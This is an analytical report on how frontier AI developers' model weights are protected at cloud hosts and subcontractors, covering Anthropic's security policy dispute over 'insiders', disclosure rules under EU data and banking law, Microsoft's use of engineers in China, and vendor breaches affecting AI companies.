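Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force in 2025 included a security standard, ASL-3, that required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covered included criminal groups, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten other organisations with state-level resources.

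On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the standard, Anthropic widened the exclusions. It had previously expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. The term referred to access rather than skill, and covered any insider who had continuing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered basic insiders, who had neither.

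The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. The main danger at this level was that many people would get help with biological or chemical weapons from an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a request worded to defeat the safeguards) than through theft. The relatively few employees who could steal the model didn't change the risk much.

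This reasoning is only partly convincing. A single thief who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unguarded model, whereas Anthropic can fix a jailbreak. The argument works better for a thief who would want to keep the weights secret, as a rival company probably would. But it assumes that the exclusion covers few people. Anthropic counted "employees", and the number might not be small if the exclusion extended to everyone at a host who could get near the machines.

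### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, on the day that Anthropic announced a hosting partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). Habryka runs LessWrong, the discussion site where the post appeared. He argued as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of its hosts.
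2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

The second step is mostly sound. Habryka inferred it from the regions where customers can use Claude, and several of those regions almost certainly hold copies. The third step is plausible. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had access to the hosts' cameras or to tamper-proof records of who entered. Even if it did, it would have trouble confirming that the cameras covered the right machines. But he had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's contracts, which could contain unusual safeguards.

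The fourth step fits what researchers have shown about physical access, and Habryka noted that Anthropic's own white paper called for measures that most data centres lacked. But this is a general argument about data centres and includes no test of the machines that run Claude. Habryka's standard was also somewhat stricter than Anthropic's. Weights could reasonably count as "highly protected" even if theft was technically possible, as long as the host would very probably fail to hide it.

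Habryka estimated only about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempted theft worth the risk within a year. When a critic objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, he described a case in which theft might be worthwhile. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing the weights made that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught was 10 percent. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft is worthwhile only if getting caught would cost less than 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30 percent of that value. Habryka's comparison was Volkswagen's emissions fraud, and Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days when it came out. So even on his favourable assumptions, the expected gain and loss are about equal, without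 counting the risk of prison or the loss of other cloud customers.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He wouldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply addresses the charge that Anthropic had lower standards for its hosts, but not Habryka's charge that the standard controls wouldn't stop a host whose own executives wanted the weights.

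Habryka asked directly whether the weights would be safe even then. By his account, Clinton replied in a short email that the May update had dealt with the concern. A colleague of Clinton's, apparently Holden Karnofsky, wrote publicly that the update had put the threat out of scope. The colleague also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such theft at current levels of AI capability.

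Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky thought the word naturally included people at other organisations who had authorised access, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka said he had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some security background, and that nobody outside Anthropic shared this reading. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

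Karnofsky disputed the larger number because he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". He later said that, as he understood it, hosts' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were covered, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He also said that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details.

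The three readings lead to different results for a technician who services machines running Claude and for an executive who orders a theft:

| Who counts as an insider | Technician without authorised access to weights | Executive who orders a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Covered | Covered |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Excluded | Excluded, if able to get such access |
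| Anyone with authorised access to weights | Covered | Covered, unless authorised |

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The definitions were in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the change also referred to employees. Karnofsky's later account is hard to reconcile with his first reply, since an espionage team without authorised access would be covered under it. That doesn't prove a breach. If hosts' staff were covered, a breach would depend on whether they could have taken the weights, and neither side published evidence that would settle this.

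A rogue executive is fairly unlikely, but the policy's wording matters in other cases too. Another commenter pointed out that criminals often get in by bribing or hacking someone who already has access. If organised criminals recruited a technician at a host, the policy covered the criminals but, on the broadest reading of "insider", not the technician.

### Anthropic's current policy

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major hosts, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the detailed standard. The current version, in force since 8 July, doesn't define insiders and has no provision specifically about hosts' staff.

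Anthropic now plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but doesn't list the attackers they should stop. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company hopes and expects to be highly protected against most attackers, but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness. It would be much harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking the policy today, mainly because the policy commits the company to less.

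The policy recommends more for the industry as a whole. Developers whose models could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research, would probably need security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. The recommendation for automated research makes an exception for companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime, which needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft both develop models and host other companies' models, so a regime that covered them might remove the concern Habryka raised.

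In October, Anthropic added physical data-centre security to its targets for July 2027, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on machines, without a cloud company's software underneath. This work will presumably help most at sites Anthropic controls, and less in an ordinary Amazon or Google region.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must describe its security measures and how well they work. The February 2026 report has a short appendix on weight security. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal blog. A developer that can't yet monitor all of its own staff probably sees less of what its hosts' staff do. Contractors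 at data-labelling vendors misused access to Anthropic's models in 2026 but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic may redact the Risk Reports to protect information about its partners, so they may not show outside readers how a particular host is secured.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, also covers the protection of model weights. The law requires Anthropic to follow that framework, so an ambiguity like the one over "insiders" would matter more there.

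### What a notice would have to state

An overseer that received only a host's name and a promise of "industry-standard security" couldn't judge any of this. It would need to know who holds the keys, who can enter the site, what the developer and host log, and who reads the logs. The table gives invented details for Ostrel's move to the GPU cloud.

| Subject | Too vague to use | Specific enough to judge |
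|---|---|---|
| Keys | "All weights are encrypted" | Ostrel holds the key and releases it only to machines whose attestation it has checked. The weights are decrypted while the model runs. |
| Entry | "Only authorised staff have access" | Twelve GPU cloud technicians can open the racks. Thirty of the landlord's staff can enter the building but not the cages. Nobody may open a rack alone, and two named managers can approve exceptions. |
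| Logs | "All access is logged" | The logs cover key requests, logins, outgoing traffic, entry to the room, opened racks and replaced parts. Both companies keep them for a year. |
| Readers | "Logs are monitored" | Ostrel receives the digital logs within minutes, on a system the host can't change. The GPU cloud's own security team reviews the entry logs once a week. |

An overseer could use the right-hand column to find the weak point fairly quickly. If a technician opened a rack on Monday, nobody might check the record until the following week, and the first person to check it would be a colleague. The overseer could ask Ostrel to get the entry logs daily, or ask the GPU cloud to let Ostrel see the camera footage. It could also see that the attestation check gives little protection against the twelve people who can open the machines.

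The notice should describe people by what they can reach, and avoid labels such as "insider" and "authorised". The argument over Anthropic's policy lasted so long partly because one word could mean 50 people or 3,000. A count of the people who can touch a running machine, broken down by employer, would have settled that part of the argument.

Ostrel could fill in most of this itself because it runs its own model. If the GPU cloud ran the model, Ostrel might not know who held the keys or which of the host's employees could log in. The overseer would then also need a signed statement from the host, much like the undertakings the SEC gets from companies that store brokers' records.

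## What does an overseer see when the host subcontracts?

An overseer usually sees little beyond the company the developer hired. Some European rules require information about companies further down the hosting chain, but most of it goes to customers, and the rules cover personal data and services to banks rather than model weights. Disclosure to the government can also fall short. For years Microsoft filed descriptions of how it maintained the US Defense Department's cloud systems, and officials still didn't know that some of the engineers were in China.

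### Who is in a real hosting chain?

Anthropic is buying a million Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) from the chipmaker Broadcom. According to ServerNews' Russian-language news report *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic*, two data-centre companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, provide the buildings, and a specialist cloud company, Fluidstack, sets up and services the equipment on site. Google also guarantees some of the debts. The contracts aren't public, so the last column of this table is inferred from each company's role.

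| Company | Job | Access it probably has |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Runs the models | Remote access to the machines, and control of the keys |
| Fluidstack | Sets up and services the machines | Physical access to the machines, and perhaps remote management tools |
| TeraWulf and Cipher | Provide buildings, power and cooling | Entry to the building, but normally no login |
| Broadcom | Sells the chips | None after delivery, unless it handles repairs |
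| Google | Designed the chips and guarantees debts | None from the guarantee itself |

The company that signs the main contract isn't always the one with the most access. According to CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project*, Anthropic signed a 20-year lease directly with TeraWulf in July 2026 for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, where the first machines should start up in the second half of 2027. It isn't clear whether Fluidstack will service the machines there too. A notice that named only TeraWulf, the landlord, would omit any other company that services the machines.

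Lease guarantees add a party that an overseer might not think to ask about. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. A guarantor doesn't need to touch the machines, but if a landlord went bankrupt and Google paid its debts, Google, which competes with Anthropic, might get some say over the site, depending on the contract.

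OpenAI's models may have been hosted through a longer chain of companies. In mid-2023 Microsoft was short of AI chips for its own cloud and signed a multibillion-dollar deal to rent more from CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. CoreWeave rents some of its space from Core Scientific, a data-centre operator. If Microsoft put OpenAI's models on that capacity, the chain ran from OpenAI to Microsoft to CoreWeave to Core Scientific. Microsoft's administrators would have controlled the cloud software remotely, CoreWeave's technicians would have serviced the machines, and Core Scientific's staff would have had access to the building. OpenAI, whose contract was with Microsoft, might not have known which building its weights were in.

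OpenAI now also lists CoreWeave as a direct supplier. A GPU cloud can therefore be both a developer's direct host and a subcontractor to another of that developer's hosts, and an overseer that had seen the first arrangement in a register could easily miss the second. Such overlap is probably common, since CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* counts nine of the ten leading model providers as users of its cloud, which spans 43 data centres.

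Outsiders learn about these chains mostly from what companies tell investors. In July 2026, Cape Fear Advisors pieced together Anthropic's commitments in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* and found many of them in other companies' filings. TeraWulf reported the Kentucky lease. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters. A separate financing company had bought Google chips and was leasing them to Anthropic, so the chips' owner may neither run nor house them. CoreWeave disclosed its deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

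Investors need to know about large sums, but they can often do without the customer's name. In July the data-centre developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease worth $19.6 billion with a customer it described only as investment-grade. Two months later, insider.gr's *Deal 35 δισ. δολαρίων για Anthropic και Lambda* relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic would rent computing power from Lambda, another GPU cloud, in a Texas data centre that Hut 8 is developing. If the lease is for that site, the tenant could be Lambda or another company between Lambda and Hut 8. Someone who read only Hut 8's announcement would have had no reason to connect the building with Claude.

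### Notice under data protection law

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has the most widely used rule on subcontractors. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an accounting firm puts its clients' details into a business version of Claude, the firm is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. The cloud company that hosts Claude is a sub-processor, the European term for a subcontractor that handles personal data.

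Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it uses a sub-processor. Most suppliers ask for general authorisation in the contract. They must then tell the controller about each planned addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. The notice goes to the accounting firm, not a regulator. A data protection authority can ask for the information in an investigation, but nobody has to send it unless asked.

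The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 22/2024 that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. Processors should supply these details without being asked and keep them current. The controller also needs a description of what each company further down the chain does with the data, according to the law firm Freshfields. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that risk affects only how thoroughly the controller has to check each company.

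On paper, every business customer in the EU should be able to name every company in the chain that handles its personal data, which is more than any frontier AI law requires of developers. But like the Chinese and US data rules, the EU rule mostly leaves out weights and evaluation logs. A landlord that supplies only power and secure space arguably doesn't process personal data, even though its staff can physically reach the machines.

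Developers meet the rule partly by publishing lists of sub-processors. The table compares OpenAI's (2026) list, updated in July, with a June copy of Anthropic's list. The copy comes from *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) by StackPosture, a site that tracks such lists. Anthropic's terms are from its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), part of its contract with business customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
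|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras | Google, AWS and Microsoft, plus Palantir's cloud for the government version |
| Location | Countries for each company | "Worldwide" for the three main clouds |
| Data-centre landlords | None | None |
| Notice of a new company | To anyone who signs up; the list gives no period | "Reasonable notice" before the company gets access to personal data |
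| Time to object | Not on the list | 15 days |

OpenAI's list is much more useful to an overseer. It shows 25 countries where OpenAI's cloud suppliers may process customers' data, including five for CoreWeave: Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names the outside companies, such as TaskUs in the Philippines, that may receive samples of content that OpenAI's systems have flagged. Nothing obvious prevents an overseer from signing up for the notifications, which are free.

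Anthropic's list names no specialist GPU cloud, although Anthropic had deals with several by the summer of 2026. The omission may be justified, since some of those machines hadn't started up and others might only train models or run internal tests. A host that receives no customer's personal data doesn't belong on the list, even if it holds a copy of every model Anthropic has. The list can therefore be accurate and still omit hosts that an overseer of AI developers would want to know about.

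Anthropic's customers can object to a new sub-processor only on reasonable privacy or security grounds, and they count as having agreed if they don't object within 15 days. If they do object, they and Anthropic "work together in good faith" on a solution, but the addendum doesn't give the customer a veto. Anthropic also promises to tell customers within 48 hours of learning about a breach that affects their personal data. A customer could hear about a breach at one of Anthropic's hosts before any US state did, or even if no state had to be told.

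StackPosture notes that old lists are hard to find because suppliers usually overwrite them. An overseer trying to find out where customers' data was on a past date might have to rely on a copy that somebody happened to save.

### A bank's right to object

Banks have stronger rights. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets out what DORA requires a bank to do about subcontractors when a technology service supports one of its critical or important functions.

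Before signing, the bank has to decide whether the supplier may subcontract the service. If so, the supplier must be able to identify every subcontractor that supports the function. The bank has to assess the risks of each subcontractor's location and of depending on too few companies. The contract must cover where subcontractors process or store data. Each subcontractor has to give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does.

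The supplier has to tell the bank about any later material change it plans, early enough for the bank to assess it, and the contract sets a reasonable notice period. The supplier may go ahead only if the bank approves or doesn't object within that period. This is a non-objection rule in which the bank has the role a regulator would normally have. If the supplier ignores an objection, the bank can end the contract, provided the contract gives it that right.

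An AI developer comes under these rules when it sells to a bank. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses a model from Ostrel, the invented California developer, to detect fraudulent payments, and classes this as a critical function. Ostrel is then the supplier, and the GPU cloud to which it wants to copy its weights on 1 March is a new subcontractor. If the contract sets a 30-day notice period, Ostrel has to tell the bank by 30 January, and the bank can object until the end of February. If the bank used the model only to draft advertisements, these rules would not give it a right to object.

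The bank's objection protects the service it buys but does little to protect the weights. Ostrel could keep the bank's traffic on the old host and still copy the weights to the GPU cloud on 1 March for its other customers. Ostrel could also move its evaluation logs there without telling the bank, because testing new models isn't part of that service.

An AI developer can also be a subcontractor itself. Jose Lugo's *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor*, a post on a personal site, explains that Microsoft uses Anthropic as a sub-processor for its Copilot assistant. For a bank that buys Copilot, Anthropic is already a subcontractor, and Anthropic's own hosts are a step further away.

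The rules on how far a bank has to follow such a chain were controversial when they were written. The Commission rejected the first draft in January 2025 because an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond what DORA authorised, according to *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, documentation from the software vendor Bauer Group. The final version dropped that article, but its preamble still calls it "essential" that banks identify the overall chain. Banks are to focus on subcontractors whose failure would impair the security or continuity of the service.

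Regulators see much of this only later, through the banks' registers. The exception is technology suppliers that the EU authorities have designated as critical to the financial system, which give information about their subcontracting directly to the European authority that oversees them. They do so on a standard template, under a separate regulation reproduced in Springflod's *Article 5 Template for providing information on subcontracting arrangements* (2025). This is the closest existing model for an AI overseer that wants information about subcontractors beyond the first host, because it doesn't rely on the customer to pass that information on.

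### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified material, including data that directly supported military operations. The department required anyone handling such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident.

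Microsoft got around this with "digital escorts", people in the US with security clearances. An engineer in China filed a work request, an escort picked it up, and the two met on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system. Microsoft could therefore maintain that foreign staff had no direct access. But the escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One job advertisement offered $18 an hour and required the clearance, but listed technical skills as desirable.

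Many of the escorts worked for subcontractors. Microsoft first hired them through contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin and later used staffing firms, including Insight Global. One Insight Global escort told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers based in China. Former Microsoft staff defended the system by pointing to audit logs and limits on what an engineer could disrupt. ProPublica didn't establish that any escorted engineer had attacked the government's systems.

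Microsoft said it had disclosed the system and the government had approved it. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department's technology agency in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft explained that staff who hadn't passed US screening got "escorted access" under a screened operator. In the plan, which the agency accepted, Microsoft didn't mention China or foreign engineers, or disclose that escorts could be a staffing company's contractors.

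An independent check didn't reveal the arrangement either. Microsoft hired and paid the assessor, Kratos, as the government's process allows. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos didn't say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff included people abroad, and it rejected a former Microsoft employee's claim that clients were paying for the result they wanted.

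John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question". That seems only partly right, because an overseer can't anticipate every bad arrangement, and Microsoft knew both the citizenship rule and where its engineers were. Still, a form with fields for the country and employer of everyone who can send commands to the system, directly or through someone else, would have made the omission much harder.

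Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August the Pentagon sent the company a letter about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September the Pentagon banned cloud companies from using staff in China on its systems. It also required escorts to be technically qualified in what they supervise, and logs to identify the escort and the person escorted and record the country of origin and the commands used, according to ProPublica.

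Congress put the ban into law in December 2025. Accounts differ on whom it covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even under supervision. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. Only the first description would cover a Chinese citizen who works for Microsoft in Seattle. The law also required a briefing to Congress by June 2026 and yearly briefings for three years after that. The Pentagon didn't respond when ProPublica asked about the investigation in December 2025.

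### Leaks through vendors

Even vendors that don't host a developer's main systems have exposed its material. In June 2025 journalists found that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had left confidential documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link. An overseer given advance notice would have known that Scale held such material, but not how Scale shared its files.

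In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that measured traffic on OpenAI's site for programmers. The data included users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. It's hard to see how telling an overseer about Mixpanel beforehand would have helped, because an overseer concerned with catastrophic risk would have had no reason to object to a web analytics company. A sensible rule wouldn't have required that notice.

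The breach at Mercor was more serious. Mercor recruits experts, such as doctors and lawyers, to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Mercor confirmed the breach at the start of April 2026. An AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), lists contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers among the exposed material. The developers worried that the attackers had also obtained their training methods. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor hadn't confirmed the full extent of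 the exposure.

Notice would almost certainly not have prevented the Mercor breach. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect to AI models. They published altered versions of it, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. A list of subcontractors wouldn't normally include free software, and no overseer could have reacted within 40 minutes. A register would have helped afterwards, because the overseer could have seen at once which developers used Mercor and asked each what Mercor held.

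That question might have been useful within days. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking to release to everyone. A handful of outsiders also got in. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group worked out where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reported that there was no evidence the group had reached Anthropic's core systems.

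The group could use the model but apparently didn't obtain its weights, and reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Advance notice had a better chance of helping here than in the other three cases. A notice that listed the vendor environments from which people could reach Mythos would have given an overseer a reason to ask who had logins there. After the Mercor breach, the overseer could also have asked Anthropic whether the stolen files described how to find its unreleased models. But Anthropic could have asked itself the same questions, and an overseer would have had to act quickly.

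### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose that Ostrel had rented through a large cloud company, which placed the work with the GPU cloud. The GPU cloud rents space from a landlord, and the landlord hires a maintenance firm. Each of the first four companies reports its own subcontractor to the overseer, and each report is correct 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The 90 percent is invented. The chance that the overseer gets the whole chain right is:

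0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66 percent

If the overseer learns about each company only from the one before it, a single bad report hides everything further along:

| Company | Chance that the overseer can trace the chain this far |
|---|---|
| Cloud company | 90% |
| GPU cloud | 81% |
| Landlord | 73% |
| Maintenance firm | 66% |

The overseer is most likely to miss the companies at the far end of the chain, whose staff often have physical access to the building or the machines. To trace a full chain of four reports 90 percent of the time, it would need each report to be right about 97.4 percent of the time. If each report were right only 90 percent of the time, a register covering ten separate chains of this length would have about a 1.5 percent chance of being completely correct.

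Real errors probably aren't independent. If one badly worded form confuses all four companies, they will tend to make mistakes together, and the overseer will get the whole chain right more than 66 percent of the time, up to a maximum of 90 percent. But when the form does cause errors, it may hide several companies at once. Deliberate omissions could also cluster, for instance if a host asked its suppliers not to disclose a customer.

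Reports from both sides of each contract would help a lot. If the landlord has to name its tenant and the GPU cloud has to name its landlord, the overseer misses that link only when both reports are wrong. If each report has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, both are wrong 1 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all four links right rises to 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent. Somebody would have to compare the reports, and companies would have to refer to each other by consistent names. But Cape Fear Advisors found much of Anthropic's hosting this way, by reading its suppliers' filings.

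## What changes when a few cloud companies host most developers?

Amazon and Microsoft each host both Anthropic and OpenAI, so trouble at either cloud company could affect both developers at once. An overseer could probably reject a small host but would struggle to reject either of these two. Britain and the EU now supervise the largest cloud companies directly, but they do so to keep banks and other financial firms running, which does little to protect a developer's model weights.

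### Who hosts whom

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and had to describe its suppliers. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). It will also pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the same newspaper's *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a press report about a draft of the filing, and the report lists up to another $86 billion for two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda.

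OpenAI has made no public filing, so its figures come from company announcements and press reports. A German article for investors, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), collected these in December. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported the newest contract, which is with a small cloud company that uses AMD's chips. A dash in the table means these accounts give no amount, but the developer may still use the host.

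| Host | Anthropic's commitment | OpenAI's commitment | Develops its own large models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $110 billion, to 2036 | $138 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | $250 billion | Yes |
| Google | $114.5 billion, to 2033 | – | Yes |
| Oracle | – | About $300 billion | No |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | – | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | – | No |
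| CoreWeave | Reportedly $6.8 billion | Up to $22.4 billion | No |
| Cerebras | – | More than $20 billion | No |
| TensorWave | – | 457 megawatts for six years | No |

Many of OpenAI's amounts are upper limits. The table measures how much capacity a developer has bought, but a host with a small contract may still hold a full copy of the weights.

Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for about 60 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic have committed, based on totals in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The ordinary cloud market is about as concentrated, but its top three includes Google instead of Oracle. AWS had 26 percent of that market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined share of 61 percent was almost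 unchanged from a year earlier.

Those market shares could easily mislead an overseer. Oracle had only 4 percent, yet it has OpenAI's largest contract, and OpenAI trained Astra-6 at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. AI services make up only about a third of the market Synergy measures, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy also counts Anthropic as a cloud company, with 2 percent, although Anthropic runs most of its models on other companies' machines.

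Google and SpaceXAI own many of the data centres that run their models, so they depend much less on outside hosts. A rule about outside hosting would therefore cover Anthropic and OpenAI more fully than two of their main rivals.

### When a shared host fails

On 26 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for programmers went down for several hours. OpenAI blamed a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but switching to them required manual work by the cloud provider. A list of hosts would not have revealed this weakness, because the problem was how long it took to switch to the copies.

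An AWS failure in Virginia in October 2025 disrupted many websites and apps, including the AI search service Perplexity. A month later, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic for other companies, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach. Cloudflare could interrupt both services without holding either developer's weights, so it might not appear in a register of weight locations.

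These outages ended within a day or so, and no weights were lost. A longer failure at a big site would be more serious because developers have little spare capacity. Anthropic warns investors that its other sites might not be able to cover the loss of a large facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it uses several hosts, but notes that contracted capacity isn't necessarily powered and online.

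Customers might not cope well either. In a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off the service, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), though Zapier sells a way to connect different AI tools, and respondents may have overstated the disruption. But switching hosts wouldn't help these customers if the developer itself had to stop. In the summer of 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone, as one technology executive told ITPro.

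A host can also fail financially. OpenAI has promised its hosts more than $730 billion, but its revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below its internal plan. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 percent in a day, CoreWeave's 12.2 percent and Cerebras's 17.7 percent. OpenAI's contract may account for about 45 percent of Oracle's order backlog, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*, and Oracle's credit rating is one step above junk.

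If OpenAI couldn't pay a host, the host might cut security staff or sell sites. CoreWeave serves most of the leading developers, so one developer's missed payments could leave several others with their weights held by a company in financial trouble. This is speculative, and OpenAI accounts for at most about 17 percent of CoreWeave's backlog. Still, an overseer would want to know how much of a host's income comes from a single developer, and none of the notices in earlier sections would include that figure directly.

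### Hosts that own or compete with developers

Amazon owns about 9 percent of Anthropic and holds notes that could convert into another 11 percent. Its agreement caps its ownership at 12 percent, but Amazon can waive the cap. Google owns at least 6.6 percent, with a cap of 14.99 percent that it can also waive. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon therefore has a financial interest in two developers that compete with each other and with Amazon.

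Amazon and Google receive non-voting Anthropic shares, as thezvi explains, so their stakes don't give them ordinary control. Their influence comes more from what they supply. Cloud companies' sales channels brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. At the end of 2025, cloud partners were also responsible for collecting 60 percent of the money Anthropic's customers owed it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

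In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models and that conflicts of interest could affect its access to computing power. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, so the warning isn't evidence that a host has done any of this.

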